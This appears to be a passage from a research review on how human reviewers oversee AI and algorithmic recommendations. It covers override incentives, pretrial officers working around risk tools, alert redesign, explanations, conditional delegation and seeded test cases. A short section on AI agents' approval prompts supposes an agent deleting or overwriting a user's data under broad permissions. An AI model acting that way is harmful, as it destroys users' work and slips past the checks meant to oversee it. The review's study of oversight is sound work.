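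The workers mostly seemed afraid of looking unsure of themselves. At the end, they chose which quality their employer would praise in public feedback. When the feedback would also mention their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment rose from 12% to 26%. The fear was reasonable, because when Almog later asked some of them to score other workers, they penalised three switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. Assuring workers that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference.

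A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), removed the career incentive. All 220 participants had to join a video call of a minute or two with a stranger to hear whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI with other people's. Apparently to avoid mild embarrassment, this half used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

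An audience pushes people towards whatever it respects, so neither experiment shows that observation always increases overrides. Freelancers who want to look competent have reason to show independence, but Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain. Reviewers would presumably also override less if a supervisor monitored their override rate for signs of disobedience. In each case, reviewers change their decisions for reasons unrelated to whether the output is wrong.

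### What happens when there is no time to check?

In the model, reviewers under time pressure stop checking and rely on their prior beliefs, so those who trust the system approve its outputs and those who distrust it reject them. The evidence so far is thin and covers only people who trust the system.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. About half of the AI's cell detections were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

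The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had originally been right ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Half of these cases occurred with a countdown and half without, so time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it did seem to make them larger. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the images, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate.

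The rise in reliance is better supported than the comparison of errors, because it draws on nearly all the assessments, while the comparison uses 19 cases in each condition. Some of those cases may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since an expert's estimate of the same image can change over two weeks without AI help. Relying on the AI was also partly sensible, since the experts' average error under the countdown was 15.3 points without it and 12.2 with it.

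Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether hurried people rely on automation more or less. The model would predict these mixed results if some participants trusted the tool and others didn't, but this experiment didn't measure distrust. The researchers also acknowledge that a countdown is an imperfect substitute for a heavy caseload. A pathologist with sixty slides waiting can still spend five minutes on one of them by spending less time on the others.

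### Working around the system

Besides approving an output, overriding it or checking it, many reviewers can get the result they want without recording an override. Suppose this workaround carries a penalty of 2 points for effort and risk. The third reviewer in the first table approved everything because an override carried a penalty of 5. That reviewer can now quietly reject each output for an expected loss of 2 + (1 − 0.6) × 5 = 4 points, compared with 6 for approving it. If checking were also easy, at c = 2, the best choice would be to check every output and quietly work around the wrong ones, for an expected loss of 3.2 points. That person would be a good reviewer, but the log would contain no overrides.

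The best evidence on how this happens comes from *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), which draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Most were pretrial officers or their supervisors. These officers usually interview the defendant in jail, calculate the risk score and send the judge a report with a recommendation, so they handle the tool's output before the judge sees it.

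A Virginia officer who disagrees with the tool can enter a formal override and justify it in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. They can avoid the limit by describing "mitigating" or "aggravating" circumstances to the court without entering an override. The tool's recommendation then stays in the record, alongside text that may persuade the judge to ignore it. Another place Riley studied had no formal override policy. The head of pretrial services there brought cake to the judges' meetings and arranged for her supervisors' written narratives to go into the case files.

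Officers can also change what goes into the tool. Virginia's manual leaves some questions open to interpretation. One officer counted a defendant as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, even off the books, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Those two may just have understood the rule differently, but another officer described deliberately changing the answers on employment and drug history when a defendant was close to the line between recommendations. He would "go back and play with it" to see whether the result changed, and sometimes kept the change if he thought it legitimate.

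Sometimes the tool produces no score. Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had refused interviews, so that the staff wouldn't have to arrange them. A judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative.

Many of the formal overrides were defensive. One officer never recommended bail for people accused of sexual offences against children, because of how it would look, although many of them had no criminal record. Another recommended against bail for anyone charged with rape, so that nobody could blame the pretrial office if the person offended again. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer said. In the model's terms, this officer feels a large L and almost no m, because the judge can still correct a harsh recommendation. One agency protected itself more simply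 by printing a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

Other officers cared about more than the missed court dates and new arrests that the tool predicts. Several thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, and one who feared they would die overrode recommendations to release them. Riley points out that another officer with the same concern might recommend release and counselling, so an officer's motive alone is not enough to predict the direction of an override.

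Riley classifies overrides along four dimensions: formality (the extent to which rules or conventions govern the behaviour), traceability (whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer), observability (who can see it) and enforceability (whether it breaks an explicit rule). The three main routes in Virginia rate roughly as follows.

| | Formal override | Narrative to the judge | Adjusted answer |
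|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | High | Moderate | Low |
| Traceability | Recorded as an override | Recorded only as text | A record of the answer, but perhaps not of the change |
| Observability | The judge and the state agency | Mainly the judge | Usually nobody |
| Enforceability | Counts towards the 15% limit | Does not count towards it | Hard to enforce where the manual is vague |

These officers mostly spoke about safety, blame and professional judgment. Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, give better evidence about resentment. They say it caused the foot-dragging and spoiled data that Pruss described among police and court staff, who feared losing skills and being watched more closely by managers. Riley cites earlier reports of police who ignored the "hot spots" that software flagged for patrol. Riley also cites reports of police who interfered with the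 antennae on their patrol cars so that managers couldn't listen to them, a motive unrelated to the accuracy of the predictions.

Such behaviour also occurs outside the police. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* compared legal professionals with web journalists and found foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism in both groups. Managers learn from open criticism what their staff think is wrong with the system, whereas foot-dragging and gaming hide it.

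### Why recorded overrides can mislead

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pretrial officer handles 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and may override at most 15%. The officer disagrees with 30 of the 100 and is quite good at finding the wrong ones.

| How the officer opposed the recommendation | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Formal override | 3 | 12 |
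| Narrative to the judge | 9 | 1 |
| Adjusted answer | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 16 of 20 | 14 of 80 |

The officer's true catch rate is 80% and the false-override rate is 17.5%. But the officer has used most of the permitted overrides on defendants with alarming charges, where an override is easiest to defend, and has dealt with most of the real errors by other means.

An auditor who has only the log sees the 15 formal overrides. The adjusted answers also changed the tool's recommendations, so four wrong ones now look right and one right one looks wrong. In the log, 17 recommendations appear wrong, of which the officer overrode 3 (18%), and 83 appear right, of which the officer overrode 12 (14%). On these figures, the officer looks almost useless and the tool's error rate appears to be 17% instead of 20%. If the agency retrained the tool on the log, the tool would learn almost nothing from an officer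 who had found four-fifths of its mistakes.

An officer who never looked at the evidence could also appear very selective by quietly working around good recommendations and formally overriding only obvious errors. Studies of how accurately judges override risk scores have a related problem, because they generally take the score and recommendation as given. If an officer has adjusted the answers behind the score, a judge who follows the recommendation is partly following the officer.

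Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technology moves discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of an organisation instead of removing it. Riley's comparison of two states suggests that tighter rules can do the same. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres and uses a tool that needs no interview, which leaves local officers fewer answers to adjust. But its pretrial officers still write reports on each defendant's finances, past conduct and drug use, which they can use to steer a judge towards release or detention. Stricter control also requires closer surveillance of staff, and surveillance was one reason the people Brayne and Christin studied resented the algorithms.

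## Which changes to the task make overrides more selective?

An organisation can redesign the review instead of policing reviewers. In the model of the reviewer's decision, a reviewer who rejected everything would have started checking outputs if checking had taken less effort, even with the same opinion of the system. Most of the redesigns that hospitals and researchers have tried are meant to make checking easier or to reduce the number of outputs that aren't worth checking. Trials of these redesigns often report only whether people overrode the system more or less often, not whether they overrode it in the right cases.

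### Fewer alerts, better aimed

In the earlier example, a doctor received 200 medication alerts a month, 10 of them about real dangers. Suppose the hospital adds a filter that checks each patient's record and suppresses 130 of the 190 false alarms, along with 2 of the real warnings. The doctor now gets 68 alerts, and the share that concern real dangers rises from 5% to 12%. At two minutes each, checking them all takes two and a quarter hours instead of nearly seven.

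If a doctor responds to the filter by reading every alert and heeding the 8 real ones, eight patients out of ten are protected. A doctor who still dismisses four in five at random protects one or two, slightly fewer than before. So the filter helps only if it changes how the doctor treats the remaining alerts. The log would also overstate the share of patients the first doctor protected, because it omits the 2 suppressed warnings.

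Ranking alerts by severity carries less risk of losing a real warning. The software interrupts the doctor only with alerts about the most serious dangers and shows the rest without interrupting. The Boston-area practices already ranked alerts this way, but the prescribers who overrode most often still dismissed many valid ones. Because there was no comparison group, it is unclear whether they would have dismissed more under an unranked system.

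A hospital could also send interaction alerts to a pharmacist, who knows the drugs better than most doctors and isn't in the middle of a consultation. That should make the alerts easier to check and the checks more reliable. But the pharmacist may not know that the patient took both drugs last year without trouble, so some alerts would still have to go back to the doctor.

A hospital campus in Singapore combined several changes of this kind. In *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records*, Ng, Kansal and colleagues compared its interruptive alerts in 2018 with those in 2021, after two years of redesign. A committee of clinicians, pharmacists and informatics staff looked for alerts that were common, often overridden or of little use, and asked the people concerned what to do about them. It removed an alert that made doctors record, for every new inpatient, that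 staff should attempt resuscitation, because staff would do so by default. Allergy alerts had appeared whenever someone opened the orders page, even just to read it, and the committee limited them to when someone ordered a drug. It also stopped sending them to nurses, who had no authority to update allergy records, and started sending them to dentists, whom the old design had left out by mistake.

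Interruptive alerts fell by 59.6%, although the hospital increased the kinds of alert from 54 to 360. The share that staff acted on rose from 8% to 54.7%. Ng and colleagues estimate that the reduction saved 3,600 hours of staff time a year.

Some of that rise would have happened even if staff had not changed their behaviour, because deleting ignored alerts raises the share of the remaining alerts that people act on. In 2018, staff acted on about 80 of every 1,000 alerts. By 2021, there were 404 alerts for every 1,000 in 2018, and staff acted on about 221 of them. If the hospital had only deleted ignored alerts, staff would still have acted on 80, and the share would have risen to about 20%. Staff evidently responded to more alerts, though some of the new kinds may have required easier actions.

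The seven alerts that the committee redesigned in detail, however, fired 74% fewer times, and the share acted on rose from 32.6% to 72.6%. Every 1,000 alerts before the redesign, which led to about 326 actions, were therefore replaced by 260 alerts and about 189 actions. Many of the lost actions were probably pointless, such as recording the default on resuscitation, but some may have been useful.

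"Acted on" meant any response other than cancelling, dismissing or just acknowledging the alert, so the figure includes wrong actions as well as right ones. The programme clearly lowered the override rate, but finding out whether staff became better at telling real warnings from false alarms would take a review of patients' charts, which Ng and colleagues recommend for future studies. Hospitals also changed in other ways between 2018 and 2021, not least because of the pandemic.

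### Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user's permission along the way. These requests pose a problem like the one with medication alerts, except that the careless response is to approve. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in an afternoon, of which 97 are to read a file or run a harmless test and 3 would delete data the user needs. A user who approves every request without reading it is right 97% of the time but still loses the data.

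Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an alternative called steering, in which the user sets the agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts. The user in the example could let the agent read and test freely but require it to ask before deleting anything. The user would then see 3 prompts instead of 100, each worth a careful look.

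Permissions can also fail, because they apply to kinds of action and a harmful step can belong to a permitted kind. An agent with permission to edit files could overwrite the only good copy of a dataset without asking. Data & Society note that agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread quickly. They therefore consider it necessary to also monitor the agent during the task and audit its work afterwards. One laboratory's experience can't establish how many harmful steps people stop under each arrangement. To find out, a developer would have to count the harmful requests users approve with frequent prompts and with rare ones, and add the harmful steps the looser permissions let through without a prompt.

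### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers who have seen an AI's answer can't easily tell what they would have thought without it. In *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a system for evaluating documents, reviewers therefore have to complete their own evaluation before seeing the AI's. The software then puts the two side by side and highlights where they differ.

In the DocBot example, the doctor's first view would conflict with 8 of DocBot's 10 wrong diagnoses and 18 of its 90 right ones. If the doctor treated every conflict as a sign that DocBot was wrong, the catch rate would be 80%, the false-override rate 20% and d′ about 1.7. So a doctor who is worse at diagnosis than DocBot can still be good at detecting its errors, as long as the two tend to misdiagnose different patients.

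The warning's value depends on how the doctor handles the 26 disagreements. A doctor who always sticks with their first view does worse than DocBot alone. To do better than DocBot, a doctor who re-examines the patient, perhaps with another test, has to settle more than 18 of the 26 correctly. Settling all 26 correctly would raise accuracy to 98%, leaving 2 errors where the doctor and DocBot agreed on the wrong answer.

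This takes a lot of time. If a diagnosis takes four minutes and a second look takes six, the doctor spends 556 minutes on 100 patients, compared with 400 without DocBot. *DOCUEVAL* also gives reviewers a structured rationale for each criterion, with excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy, so that they can verify a result without redoing the whole evaluation, but by then they have already done it themselves. An organisation that bought the AI to save labour would presumably use this procedure only where an error would have serious consequences.

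In several experiments described earlier, including those by Almog and by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the results can't show what difference answering first made. They do suggest that people are attached to their first answer. When nobody could see how often they used the AI, Almog's freelancers still kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements, although they knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

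Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's output is useful even if they continue to dislike the system, because that first answer can't be a reaction to the output. If a reviewer then abandons a correct answer because the AI agrees with it, the record will contain both answers. A resentful reviewer could still enter a careless first answer, and the extra work may add to their resentment.

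### Do explanations help?

An explanation can make checking easier by pointing the reviewer to the evidence, but it can also persuade the reviewer that checking is unnecessary. Researchers at Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, found more of the second effect in a field experiment.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 real entries to a competition on health equity. Of the screeners, 72 were experts affiliated with MIT Solve and 156 were community screeners. They made 3,002 decisions about whether to pass an entry to the next round. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes saw a recommendation from GPT-4, an older language model, with or without a written rationale. The researchers chose the conditions and entries at random.

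| | No AI | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI would pass the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI would reject it | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Agreed when the AI would reject it on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made little difference to overall agreement. Nearly all of its effect was on rejections for subjective reasons, where people working without the AI had disagreed with it most often. On objective criteria, which a screener could check against the entry, the rationale had no effect beyond that of the recommendation alone. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

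In a supplementary analysis, outside judges rated the quality of the entries, and people who saw only the AI's recommendations chose better entries than people who also read rationales or people who worked without AI. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but it also found no gain in quality from adding rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. According to that version, rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, by suppressing what the researchers call "productive overrides". In this report's terms, the rationales lowered the catch rate for wrong rejections.

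The versions differ on whether AI with a rationale is better than no AI, and quality here is measured by expert opinion. In each version, a recommendation with a rationale did no better than the recommendation alone, which is the comparison a designer would care about.

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely people examined an entry. When the AI gave a rationale for rejecting an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Clicking about 2.7 times as much (one unit on a natural log scale) went with 33% higher odds of passing the entry. The researchers interpret this as a sign of scrutiny, but people who had already decided to disagree may have clicked more to find reasons for disagreeing.

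Other research helps explain why the rationales failed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. In one earlier experiment, an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer without doing either. A haemorrhage tool that displays the current scan beside last year's would make checking easier, because the radiologist could quickly see whether the bright spot is new.

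Explanations have also had some partial successes. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which written explanations from a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone, but did make their confidence better match whether they were right. A hospital could use this by having physicians ask a colleague about the decisions they are unsure of, which might catch errors that the explanation did not. Highlighted phrases made the Snapchat moderators described earlier faster without making them less accurate.

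An explanation can also lead people to override an AI more often without making them more selective. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI if the explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task. They reasonably suspected the AI of gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate, so the suspicion hadn't helped them identify which outputs were wrong. This is one of the few cases where researchers can trace distrust of particular outputs to its source.

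Professionals may not use an explanation at all. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactual explanations on eight sitting judges in two American states. These explanations describe how a small change to the defendant's record, such as one fewer prior conviction, would change the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment. If a trivial change turns "detain" into "release", the judge learns that the recommendation is fragile. All eight judges used the tool in their ordinary work, and they decided each invented case before seeing the explanation.

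At first the judges thought that the defendant's record had actually changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they felt bound to judge the defendant in front of them, even after the researchers explicitly coached them in what the information meant. Yacoby and colleagues suspect the cause is legal training, which teaches judges to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, whereas these explanations were about the model. The judges also saw the explanation only after they had decided, which can't have helped. The study is too small to establish how common the reaction is, with eight judges working through four or five cases each, but judges are the people such explanations are supposed to help.

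### Adjusting an output

Some reviewers object less to the AI's advice than to having to accept or reject it outright. A system can let them adjust an output instead, for example by moving a risk score from 5 to 4. Limiting the change to one step reduces the damage a hostile reviewer can do, but it also prevents a careful one from correcting a badly wrong 6 to a 2. Reviewers already make adjustments unofficially, as when a Virginia pretrial officer changed a defendant's answers to see whether the recommendation would change. An official option would at least leave a record.

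In an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, Greek teachers could replace a suggested mark with any other, yet they removed only about half of the error when an AI had supposedly marked too harshly. Letting people adjust an output seems to encourage compromise. Teachers who had to either accept the mark or reject it and enter their own from scratch might have corrected the whole error, but the experiment had no such group.

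### Choosing the cases the AI may decide

Reviewers can also exercise control before the AI produces anything. In conditional delegation, people write rules that define where they trust a model, and the model acts only in those cases. The rest go to human reviewers or another system. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues for this sort of division in general, on the ground that people add more value by deciding whether to trust an AI than by checking everything it does.

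Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 comments as abusive and 700 of the flags are right. Moderators notice that it is reliable when a comment contains certain insults, so they write rules that let it remove those comments without review. The rules cover 500 flags, 450 of them right, so the classifier is now right 90% of the time when it acts by itself, up from 70%. The other 500 flags, half of them wrong, go to people. Sending them to people is in effect a bulk override, with a catch rate of 83% (250 of the 300 wrong flags) and a false-override rate of 36% (250 of the 700 right ones). The false overrides do little harm because a person still looks at each comment and has good reason to read carefully when half the flags are wrong.

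In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on 240 American crowdworkers. Each spent about ten minutes searching a collection of comments for keywords, reading the results, and writing at least ten keyword rules. Three groups could see the model's predictions, and two of those also got some explanation of them. The fourth group never saw the model and wrote rules that would report every comment containing the keyword, as Reddit moderators already can. Half of the participants worked with comments similar to the model's training data, and half with Reddit comments that were less similar to it.

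The outcome was precision, the share of reported comments that were abusive. On both collections, the model with people's rules was more precise than the model alone. On the familiar comments, it was also more precise than the keyword rules alone, so people and the model did better together than separately. On the Reddit comments, the keyword rules alone were more precise, so moderators there would have been right to leave the model out.

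Higher precision means the rules report fewer innocent comments, which raises the catch rate for the model's wrong flags. Precision does not measure how much abuse the rules miss, so a moderator could get excellent precision with one rule about one unmistakable insult and contribute almost nothing to the classifier.

Explanations helped people write rules faster here, but participants who saw a list of the words the model relied on most wrote rules that overlapped much more with that list. They were probably borrowing the model's idea of abuse, although the rules were meant to express their own.

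Delegation would also let a distrustful moderator reject everything at once, by writing rules that never apply. A manager could notice and discuss such rules more easily than 1,000 separate overrides. Moderators who fear for their jobs have another reason to avoid delegating, because each good rule gives the software work that they used to do.

### What reviewers want from the job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people who had marked exams in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that had marked students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each, and then designed on paper the interface they would have liked.

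Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which is close to the judgement-first procedure but without enforcement. They soon found they couldn't finish. Participants described being frustrated, bored and burdened with extra work, and some felt useless. Responsibility bothered one group in particular, and a member said that somebody had to answer for a grade and "we can't say it is the AI".

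Which answers participants chose to check seems to have affected how they felt about the work. One concentrated on answers with full marks, where any error would be in the student's favour, and felt guilty about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unjustly, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group did. But that reviewer might catch nearly all the overly harsh marks and none of the overly generous ones.

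The groups' paper prototypes sorted answers so that reviewers could start with borderline cases or with those where the AI was least confident. One participant described these as the answers "where they need me most". Some designs let the reviewer change the marking scheme and immediately see how all the marks would change, so one correction would apply to many answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer so that reviewers wouldn't go back to marking everything. As a result, an answer the reviewer approved would look the same in the log as one they never opened. One group wanted a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias.

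They combine these ideas with the SMART theory of job design, which holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. The link to oversight is plausible, since a reviewer who finds the work pointless has little reason to put effort into checking. But nobody has used the resulting interfaces for oversight, so there is no evidence yet that they help reviewers catch a larger share of errors.

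### Who took part in the trials?

Very few of these changes have faced the reviewers who need them most.

| Change | Who took part | Their attitude to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts (Ng and colleagues) | Everyone at the hospital campus | Not measured |
| Written rationales (Lane and colleagues) | Experts and community screeners | Varied; those who trusted AI followed it more |
| Counterfactual explanations (Yacoby and colleagues) | Judges who agreed to an interview | Mixed reasons for following or ignoring the tool |
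| Conditional delegation (Lai and colleagues) | Paid crowdworkers | Mild trust, 3.6 out of 5 on average |
| Better job design (Faas and colleagues) | Recruited exam markers | Some scepticism and frustration |

The Singapore programme is the only one that reached people whether or not they wanted to take part, so its staff presumably included some who were tired of alerts. Junior doctors were not on the committee that redesigned the alerts, because their postings were too short. In the screening experiment, people with less trust in AI overrode it more often, but that alone doesn't show whether they overrode the right entries or whether a rationale affected their accuracy differently from that of other participants.

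Conditional delegation has not been tested with sceptical professionals. The closest case came before the experiment, when Lai and colleagues let a version of their model report comments on a Reddit forum without any delegation rules. The moderators asked them to switch it off because too many of the reports were wrong. Those moderators would have been ideal participants for the later experiment, since the rules were designed to fix their specific and well-founded complaint.

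Results from willing volunteers may not apply to reviewers who distrust the AI. At the costs in the first row of the earlier model, a reviewer who thinks 60% of outputs are wrong will check them if a check costs 2 points. A reviewer who thinks 80% are wrong will reject everything unread unless the cost of a check falls below 1.2. Halving that cost from 4 to 2 would therefore get the first reviewer to start checking, but not the second.

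## How can an organisation check its reviewers without making things worse?

Override rates won't show a hospital whether its doctors catch more errors after it redesigns its alerts. To find out, it can add cases with known answers to the queue, ask a second person to review the same case, audit a random sample of decisions, or compare decisions with later outcomes. Each method misses something, and any of them can alienate the reviewers whose cooperation the hospital needs.

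### Planting cases with known answers

To test the radiologists who review its haemorrhage tool's output, a hospital could start with old scans whose diagnoses were confirmed by later tests. It would attach a wrong output to some, such as one that flags an old calcification as bleeding, and a correct output to others. These seeded test cases would appear at unpredictable points in the ordinary queue and look like any other scan. The software would record each radiologist's decision without adding it to real patients' files, then reveal that the case was a test.

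The right outputs matter as much as the wrong ones. With 40 of each, the three reviewers from the earlier example would get roughly these results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors overridden, of 40 | 36 | 1 | 24 |
| Seeded right outputs overridden, of 40 | 36 | 1 | 2 |

If the hospital planted only errors, reviewer A, who rejects 90% of all outputs, would score highest. The hospital should therefore plant correct outputs too. Some of these should look suspicious at first, because even a careless reviewer will accept an obviously correct one.

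Seeded cases measure how well reviewers catch planted errors. They don't show how often the AI is wrong, and they can't include kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

### Planted threats at airports

Airport security uses tests of this kind on a large scale. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea back to at least 1964, when Broadbent discussed it for radar monitoring and industrial inspection. The modern version, threat image projection, adds a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the added image disappears and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries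 require the system and that airports also use it to identify weak screeners.

The scores do reflect how well people detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to get a real prohibited item through the checkpoint in a bag. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it.

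But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items. One reason is that the software sometimes projects a weapon onto a nearly empty tray, whereas a smuggler would probably choose a cluttered suitcase. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta and colleagues found that the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when they left out the simplest bags. Some planted images also look artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to the rest of the tray's contents. About one image in six had this flaw, though the researchers estimate that removing the flaw would lower the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

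Similarly, a hospital that planted only blatant errors might still learn which radiologists are better at the task, but the scores would overstate the share of the tool's real errors that anyone catches. The test also gets easier over time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose to around 90%, either because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images before scores get that high.

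The airport's system records only hits and misses, a weakness that a hospital could avoid. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes of a screener's decision, including false alarms. The airport couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate from its counts of rejected bags, because screeners reject many bags for good reasons other than a threat, such as a large bottle of liquid. The queue of passengers presumably keeps screeners from stopping every bag, but a reviewer with an override button may face no such pressure. For checked luggage, where the screener isn't standing next to the bag, airports can insert images of whole bags, including harmless ones. Most reviewers of AI outputs also work from records, so an organisation can insert complete cases, including some where the AI's output is right and some where it is wrong.

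### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers become less willing to report a target, decide more quickly that there isn't one, and look at fewer objects.

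*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The increase in evidence needed may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger increases.

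For someone reviewing an AI, the target is a wrong output, and reporting it means overriding the AI. If the same pattern holds, a reviewer will miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves. At the miss rates from the early experiment, someone reviewing 1,000 outputs would miss 35 errors if 500 outputs were wrong, and 3 if 10 were wrong. The improved system would still be much safer, but the reviewer would add less to its safety. These experiments mostly used letters, objects and X-rays, so the effect may differ for someone checking a written loan decision.

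Planting errors makes them less rare, which may help reviewers notice real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) by asking people to search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, people found 74.4% of real targets, up from 68.7%, when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. False alarms stayed below 2%. Most of the benefit was for the letter used in 80% of the extra trials, where detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose by three points, which was not statistically significant. A radiologist whose test cases are nearly all false flags may therefore get no better at noticing bleeds that the tool missed.

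Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners there said it made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but the airports may have differed in other ways. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study of seven other remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

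Feedback seems to make people more or less willing to report rare targets, depending on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even less willing to report them, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback only on planted targets reminds people that targets exist.

Planted errors could do harm if the reviewer already distrusts the AI. Suppose 2% of an AI's outputs are wrong, and for every 100 real outputs the organisation plants 5 wrong ones and 5 right ones. The reviewer sees 7 errors in 110 cases, about three times the real rate. This may make a reviewer who approves everything more careful, but a distrustful one may take it as proof that the system is as bad as they thought. Revealing each planted case straight after the decision and publishing the AI's real error rate should reduce the risk. None of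 these experiments tested planted errors on people who distrusted an AI.

### How many test cases are enough?

If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40), or 7.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 15 points either way, from 45% to 75%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 370 seeded errors. If 3% of the queue is seeded errors and the reviewer handles 100 cases a day, the reviewer sees three seeded errors a day. At that rate, 40 take about 13 working days and 370 take about six months.

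Small tests are especially misleading when used to rank reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers all have the same true catch rate of 60%, and each gets 40 seeded errors. By luck alone, the best will typically score about 75% and the worst about 45%. A manager who rewarded the best reviewer and retrained the worst would be responding to chance. In the next round, both would probably score close to 60%, and the manager might conclude that the retraining had worked.

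Forty cases are enough to distinguish someone who catches 90% of errors from someone who catches 30%. Ranking reviewers takes more cases, and how many more depends on how much their true catch rates differ. Researchers judge how well scores separate people by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around 60%, 40 seeded errors give a reliability of about 0.63, and a little over 90 are needed to reach 0.8.

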